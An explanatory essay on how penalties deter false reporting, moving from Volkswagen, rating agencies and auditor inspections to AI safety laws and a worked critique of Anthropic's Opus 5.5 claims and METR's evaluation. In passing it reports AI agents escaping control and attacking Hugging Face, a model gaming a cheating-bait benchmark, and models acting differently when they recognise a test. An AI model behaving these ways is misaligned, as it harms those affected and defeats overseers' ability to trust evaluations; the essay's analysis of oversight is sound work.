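Suppose a company gains an amount *g* from a false report, for example by selling a product sooner. Someone checks a share *c* of all reports, a check exposes a false one with probability *d*, and a company that gets caught loses *P*. On average, lying costs more than it brings in when

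c × d × P > g.

The loss *P* includes fines, repaid profits and lost customers. If a report has a 20% chance of being checked, as in Gujarat's back-checks, and a check always exposes a false report, *P* must exceed five times the gain from a false report. If a check exposes only half of false reports, *P* must exceed ten times the gain.

If each report has a 20% chance of being checked, a company that files ten false reports has a 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89% chance of having at least one checked. Lying can still be profitable, because the gains add up too. Suppose each false report earns $1 million and each one caught costs $4 million. Ten of them earn $10 million and cost $8 million on average. If the first discovery leads the regulator to reopen all ten and penalise each one, the average cost rises to about $36 million. A regulator that reopens old files can therefore deter far more false reporting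 with the same fine and the same number of checks.

The later a penalty comes, the larger it has to be to deter a false report. To a company that could earn 8% a year on its money, a dollar paid in ten years costs about 46 cents today, so a penalty paid then would have to be nearly eleven times the gain instead of five. The people who decide to lie may also have left the company by then.

### Volkswagen's bill

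In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly on buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners. In January 2017 it agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. According to DW, the company estimates the total cost of the scandal at more than €30 billion ($34 billion).

Cheating could still have looked profitable beforehand. If inferior equipment saved $500 on each of 11 million cars, Volkswagen gained $5.5 billion. Even if its managers had foreseen a $34 billion loss, cheating would have been profitable on average if they put the chance of exposure below 16%. But they had little reason to expect a loss that large. Volkswagen had paid $120,000 over its earlier US case, and in 1998 the seven makers of truck engines paid a combined $83.4 million in civil penalties, plus the cost of cleaning up their engines.

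Shareholders bore most of the cost, but some employees went to prison. In 2017, US courts sentenced the engineer James Liang to 40 months and the manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years. In Germany, Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, received a suspended sentence and a €1.1 million fine in June 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany*. In May 2025, after a trial that began in September 2021, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and sent two of them to prison, one for four and a half years. Daily Sabah's *Four ex-VW managers convicted of fraud in 'Dieselgate' scandal* reported that they could still appeal and that cases against 31 more defendants were open. The court had suspended the case against Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive when the scandal broke, because of his health.

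A fifth criminal trial over Volkswagen's diesel scandal, with six defendants, was beginning in late November 2026, more than eleven years after the scandal was exposed. *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026) reports that Braunschweig's courts still deal with the scandal almost daily. A manager who approved the software for cheating emissions tests in 2006 could have collected nearly two decades of salary and pension before facing a verdict.

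### Settlements with the rating agencies

The Justice Department sued S&P in February 2013 over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs, and asked for $5 billion. Two years later S&P settled with the department, 19 states and the District of Columbia for $1.375 billion. Moody's settled a similar case for $864 million in January 2017. Neither company admitted breaking the law, and no executive at either agency went to prison.

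The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's earned $887 million from rating structured products in 2006 alone. Its settlement, paid a decade later, was slightly less than that one year's revenue. Some of the revenue came from sound ratings, so Moody's gained less than $887 million from lenient ratings in 2006, but the leniency lasted longer than a year.

In September 2024, the SEC fined six of the agencies more than $49 million in total for failing to keep messages in which staff had discussed ratings on private messaging apps. Such fines make investigators more likely to find evidence next time, though they don't directly address inflated ratings.

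### The fines nobody paid

A missing trial result is much easier to detect than a defeat device, because the registry shows which deadlines have passed. The law lets the FDA fine a sponsor up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 a day if the sponsor still hasn't complied 30 days after a formal notice. At these rates, a sponsor that held out for another year could owe over $3.6 million. Inflation adjustments have since raised both amounts.

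By 2025 the FDA had issued only a handful of formal notices and fined no one. Its letters of March 2026 again asked for voluntary compliance. In the formula, the chances of a check and of detection are both close to 100%, but the expected penalty is still zero because there are no fines. A letter is much cheaper for the agency than a contested legal case and can be enough for a sponsor who forgot, but a sponsor who knows that letters don't lead to fines can wait for one before complying.

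### Inspecting the inspectors

Regulators can't repeat every company's measurements, so some check the measurers instead. The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and the public learned that its auditor had approved misleading accounts. Every year the board inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly risky ones but also some at random, and read the working papers to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. The board publishes the faults it finds in the audits without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of the firm's general quality controls secret if the firm corrects the problems within a year.

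In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors outside the United States whose clients sell shares there. They all worked under the same US rules, but only some faced inspection, because some governments refused to let the American inspectors in. The auditors who faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Lamoreaux found no such differences before inspections began.

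This is good evidence that the prospect of inspection changes how auditors work, though the measures are indirect and governments didn't refuse inspections at random. An auditor who fears criticism may also issue unnecessary warnings.

Inspections are far less effective if a firm knows which files the inspectors will read. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained the board's confidential lists of planned inspections, with help from current and former board employees, and improved the files on those audits. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 over this and over its auditors' cheating on training exams. An inspector of AI evaluators could likewise sample transcripts, harness code and scoring decisions, but would have to keep the choice of files secret.

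### What insiders know

Dinesh Thakur, a manager at the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, discovered that the company had invented test data for many of its generic drugs. He reported it to the FDA in 2005. Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013, and the company paid $500 million to settle criminal and civil cases. Thakur received about $48 million of that money. A laboratory could have tested Ranbaxy's pills and found some bad batches, but it would not have learned that nobody had run the tests described in the company's files.

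Insiders have also described testing at AI developers. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing people at OpenAI, that the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. An outsider who repeated the tests would not have discovered the time pressure.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In health care, where a person who exposes fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. But employees need some incentive to speak up, because in 82% of the cases with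 a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities.

The SEC pays people who report securities fraud 10% to 30% of any penalties above $1 million. The new AI laws protect whistleblowers but don't pay them. California's SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who work on their most serious risks and report a danger or a breach of the act. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from this protection, which probably excludes many evaluators who work inside a developer without being its employees. Illinois requires confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU has set up a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies.

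A reward tied to the fine wouldn't achieve much under the state laws. Thirty percent of a $1 million fine is $300,000, and an AI researcher may hold shares in the developer worth many times that. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned, a practice it dropped after the press reported it.

### Who can punish a false AI safety report

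Four laws now let a government fine an AI developer for false or misleading safety information:

| Law | Who can seek or impose the fine | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Since 2 August 2026 for these fines |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
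| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | From 1 January 2027 |

The penalty amounts come from the European Commission's *Article 101*, the California analysis, Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* and the law firm Latham & Watkins. California and New York lowered their penalties before the laws were final, from a maximum of $10 million in California's case. The New York Law Journal (2025) calls New York's penalties "modest" and says the governor pressed for the reduction.

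The state fines are tiny for these companies. A developer just large enough to come under the Illinois audit rules has revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. If somebody checks one report in five and always detects a lie, a $1 million fine deters only gains below $200,000, about three and a half hours' revenue. The EU's 3% fine would deter gains of up to about two days' revenue, whatever the company's size. Releasing a model a week before a competitor could easily be worth more than either, though a false report may count as several violations and so draw a larger fine.

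The European Commission's strongest threat may be its power to order a model off the market, which resembles the threat that made Volkswagen confess. The Commission has only begun to use its powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The office can act only on what it learns. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had heard about the attack from a company's blog, according to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

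Older laws may cost developers more. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have some discretion over what counts as a violation. If a court counted one for each of a million users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major developer has identified (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). Florida had sued OpenAI in June, partly over alleged deceptive practices (Bloomberg Law, *Florida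 Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026).

### Could anyone prove that an AI evaluation was false?

A prosecutor first needs a law that covers the false statement. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, 2025). It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that exaggerated its model's programming score would not break this rule, though it might break general laws against misleading customers.

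The statement also has to be precise enough to be proved false. "The model solved 12 of 50 tasks, with five attempts at each" is easy to check against the test records. "We consider the risk very low" is an opinion, and a prosecutor would have to show that the company didn't hold it or had no reasonable basis for it.

A developer that writes its own rules gains some protection by writing them vaguely, as an early dispute over SB 53 illustrates. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but agreed that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

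In 2013, S&P tried a related defence, arguing that its promises of independent and objective ratings were "puffery", a general boast that no reasonable investor relies on. The judge rejected the argument and let the case continue. The government's case against Moody's was more specific, because Moody's had published standards for its ratings and had used more lenient ones for some securities without telling the market.

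California exempts even a precise, false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but it may also protect an evaluator who sincerely accepts a low hazard score without looking for a fault in the test harness. The EU can fine a company for negligence as well, so it wouldn't have to prove that anyone lied.

The developer holds most of the evidence. Test records can show how many times it ran an evaluation and which results it left out, but outsiders need a court order or an investigator's subpoena to get them. Bonta's office says it learned from OpenAI itself that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and heavily edited documents.

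Weak elicitation would be the hardest to prove. A developer can say it ran out of time, and a better result from an outsider six months later may only show that methods have improved. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the developer had registered its harness and budget and then fell short of them, or if internal messages showed that staff knew about a fault and didn't fix it.

Accounting law suggests one way to make false reports easier to prove and punish. The chief executive and finance chief of a US listed company must personally certify its accounts, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can face a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison. An AI developer's executives could likewise sign a statement that the system card lists every hazard evaluation the company ran on the model. The statement would be easy to check against the company's records, and the executives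 would serve any prison sentence themselves, whereas shareholders bear the cost of a fine on the company.

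## Judging a published AI evaluation: a worked example

Most people who rely on an AI evaluation have to judge it from what the developer and any outside testers publish, since they can't fine the developer or search its records. Claude Opus 5.5 is a good example because Anthropic and METR both reported on it on 22 September 2026. Anthropic released the model that day with a launch page and a system card, and METR (2026) published a summary of the tests it had run before the release.

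The capability score comes from the launch page, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic asked the model to cut load times across every page of a web app, and reports that it succeeded 39 times out of 40. Anthropic benefits from a high score, so any resulting bias would raise this figure.

The hazard claim comes from the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic writes that, by its own measurements, it has not seen "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its development work. This means that AI either has not doubled the speed at which Anthropic improves its models or has not kept it doubled. The faster a company's models help to build their successors, the less time anyone has to check that each one is safe. Anthropic's stake would push this figure down, as in other hazard evaluations.

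METR's summary and the system card are not fully independent, because METR wrote the first draft of the text that appears in the card. Anthropic could review and edit that draft, and METR signed off on the final version. Comparing the two documents is therefore only partly an independent check.

The tables below use three grades. "Shown" means outsiders can see the evidence, or METR has put its name to an account of its own work. "Developer only" means readers have only Anthropic's statement to rely on. "Not stated" means the answer is missing from both the launch page's introduction and the card's executive summary, the parts buyers and journalists are most likely to read. The body of the card may fill some of these gaps.

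### The score: 39 out of 40

| Question | Answer | Grade | Loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the test? | Anthropic | Developer only | Large |
| Who ran and scored it? | Anthropic ran it, but what counted as success is unclear | Developer only | Moderate |
| Who paid? | Presumably Anthropic | Not stated | None beyond the first two |
| What was fixed beforehand? | Unknown | Not stated | Large |
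| Which version and harness? | "Opus 5.5", with no tools, budget or settings | Not stated | Moderate |
| Could the model have known it was a test? | Possibly | Not stated | Small |
| Who saw the raw evidence? | Anthropic, and perhaps nobody else | Not stated | Moderate |
| Who could block publication? | Anthropic, on its own website | Shown | Moderate |
| What if the claim were false? | Customers might notice, and general consumer law might apply | Not stated | Small |

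The count is probably true. If the 40 attempts were independent, 39 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 99.9% for the model's real success rate on this job. That range applies only to repeats of the same job. Anthropic's wording suggests it gave the model one web app 40 times, so the score shows that the model is reliable on that app, but a company with a different app can learn much less from it.

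The biggest gap is that nobody outside Anthropic knows how many jobs it tried before choosing this one to publish. If it tried twenty and the model did well on most of them, 39 out of 40 is a fair example of the model's performance, but if this was the best of the twenty, the score mostly reflects how Anthropic chose the example.

Whether Opus 5.5 is "a major step up from Opus 5", as Anthropic calls it, depends on the test. Two days after the release, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported results from a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can in a year. Opus 5.5 ended with $9,235 on average, 17% less than Opus 5's $11,182. Each average covers only six runs, and running a vending machine has little to do with fixing a web app, so this result does not contradict Anthropic's score.

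The VentureBeat article *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists tests on which Opus 5.5 achieved some of Anthropic's best scores yet. The list does not include Vending-Bench.

The comparison with the older model is also incomplete. Anthropic writes that Opus 5 "made smaller improvements that also altered the app's behavior", but the introduction gives no count for Opus 5 to compare with the 39 out of 40. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, complains that nobody outside the company can check the launch page's claims. The complaint is right about the load-time test, unless Anthropic shares the app, but too broad for AI scores in general, since Andon Labs needed only ordinary access to run its own comparison.

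Scoring matters because a model can make a page load faster by cheating, for instance by tuning only the pages that the test measures. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs on an unfinished benchmark designed to tempt models into cheating. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and such a benchmark will produce more cheating than ordinary work does. Anthropic also seems to have checked whether the app still worked, since it noticed that Opus 5 had changed the app's behaviour. The missing scoring rule therefore does not invalidate the result, but a sentence on what counted as success would have helped.

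A buyer can fill most of these gaps by testing the model on their own app. Franzen gives the price as $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Reading two million tokens and writing 200,000 would therefore cost about $12, and forty such attempts would cost about $480, plus the time to check the results. Without such a test, it is sensible to conclude that Opus 5.5 is very good at one job of this kind, and that 97.5% is close to the most a buyer should expect elsewhere.

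### The hazard claim: no sustained doubling

Nobody can test the hazard claim with a customer account, because it concerns what happens inside Anthropic.

| Question | Answer | Grade | Loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the test? | Anthropic chose the internal measures; METR added five tasks | Developer only | Moderate |
| Who ran and scored it? | Anthropic ran the measures, and METR ran the tasks | Developer only | Moderate |
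| Who paid? | METR took no fee | Shown | Small |
| What was fixed beforehand? | The starting point and the meaning of "sustained" are missing | Not stated | Large |
| Which version and harness? | Matters little, since the claim is about the company's pace | Not stated | Small |
| Could the model have known it was a test? | Possibly in METR's tasks, but this can't affect a record of past progress | Not stated | Small |
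| Who saw the raw evidence? | Anthropic saw all of it, and METR saw much more later | Developer only | Large |
| Who could block publication? | Anthropic could edit METR's text, and METR had to sign off | Shown | Moderate |
| What if the claim were false? | Possible fines, but the claim is hard to disprove | Not stated | Moderate |

Anthropic supports the claim by saying that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". A hurried reader could mistake this for confirmation by METR, which wrote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies. METR had ten business days of API access and ran five tasks, one of which was a version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

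Some made-up figures show how little "consistent" can mean. Suppose a reader starts out 70% sure that Anthropic's claim is true. Suppose also that METR's results would look consistent with the claim nine times in ten if it were true, and six times in ten if it were false, because five tasks can't measure a whole company's pace. The reader should then be

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 78%

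sure. If the tests were good enough to look consistent only twice in ten when the claim was false, the answer would be 91%. METR's tests are probably closer to the first case, and they may be getting weaker. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that these skills are also becoming harder to measure.

An evaluator may also rely less on its own tests than on other evidence. Three weeks before the Opus 5.5 release, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model, under the same kind of agreement. It relied primarily on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR discloses this, but if Anthropic's figures were biased, METR's conclusion could be biased in the same direction.

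### What "sustained" and "AI-attributable" leave open

The claim gives a figure of "2×" but doesn't specify the starting point or how long "sustained" means. Suppose Anthropic was improving its models at a speed of 1 in 2025, 1.5 in early 2026 and 2 by September. The pace would have doubled since 2025 but risen by only a third since early 2026. "Sustained" could mean three months or a year. Anthropic may have settled both points before it looked at the data, but readers can't tell from the executive summary whether it did.

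Better evidence arrived on 5 November, six weeks after the release, when METR published the study it had carried out inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

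Anthropic's claim may still be true despite this apparent contradiction, because it covers only the "AI-attributable" part of the speedup. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI caused more than half of the rise, AI alone would have brought the pace to somewhere between 1.5 and 2, just short of doubling. At the top of METR's range, the pace went from 1 to 3, and more than half of that rise would put AI's contribution past the 2× mark. (This assumes that the effects of different causes add together, which they may not.) So Anthropic's claim could well be true, but by a much smaller margin than its wording suggests.

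Mowshowitz also recalls that the Opus 5.5 card contained an estimate of at least a 1.5× speedup. The executive summary omits that figure. Readers would have learned much more from "at least 1.5×, but not a sustained 2×" than from the second half alone, and the full statement would have sounded more worrying.

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the November study. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. METR itself was more cautious, calling an early crossing plausible. People with similar information can disagree partly because the threshold leaves so much to interpretation.

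METR itself ranks its short tests below the longer study. In its pre-release summary of the next model, Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, METR (2026) referred readers to the longer study for a view based on "much more internal information". Readers of the Opus 5.5 card had no comparable source on release day.

### Edits, money and test recognition

METR discloses in its summary that Anthropic could edit the text. That is useful, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic corrected a date or softened a conclusion. METR gave a fuller account when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review, but it warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

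Payment did not change the verdict much, because METR depends on Anthropic for access rather than money. METR takes no fee, and in August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months.

Test recognition mattered little for this claim too, but it would matter a great deal for another claim on the launch page, Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 has the best scores of any model so far on its automated audit of behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own analysis, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice in 36% of the Opus 5.5 audit transcripts. The figure was 32% for Opus 5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The post criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for not reporting whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without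 that information, a reader can't tell how well a good audit score reflects behaviour in ordinary use.

There are two reasons not to judge Anthropic too harshly. First, it has publicly called for slower AI development, and evidence of rapid acceleration would support that call, so its stake in a low figure is weaker than it first appears. Second, the executive summary includes results that reflect badly on the company. For example, when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

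### The questions that changed the verdict

Three questions were the most useful. Asking what Anthropic had fixed beforehand showed that 39 out of 40 was an example rather than a success rate, and that "2×" lacked a starting point. Asking who had seen the raw evidence showed that METR's support on release day was thin, which its later study confirmed. Asking who could change the text showed that the system card and METR's summary were not two independent accounts.

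On release day, a careful reader could have judged the hazard claim likely but poorly supported. After 5 November, the odds that it is true look closer to even, and much of the remaining doubt is about what the claim's wording means.

Anthropic could have closed several of these gaps in an afternoon:

- It could have stated how many in-house jobs it had tried, how it chose the load-time job, what counted as success, and how many times Opus 5 succeeded.
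- It could have given a range for the acceleration, the period it used as a starting point, and how long a doubling has to last to count as "sustained". None of this would teach a competitor how to train a model.
- After "consistent with this determination", it could have added that METR had not set out to check the threshold.
- It could have let METR list the edits. There is a partial precedent from March, when METR (2026) reviewed two versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks and attached an appendix explaining how its own two reviews differed.
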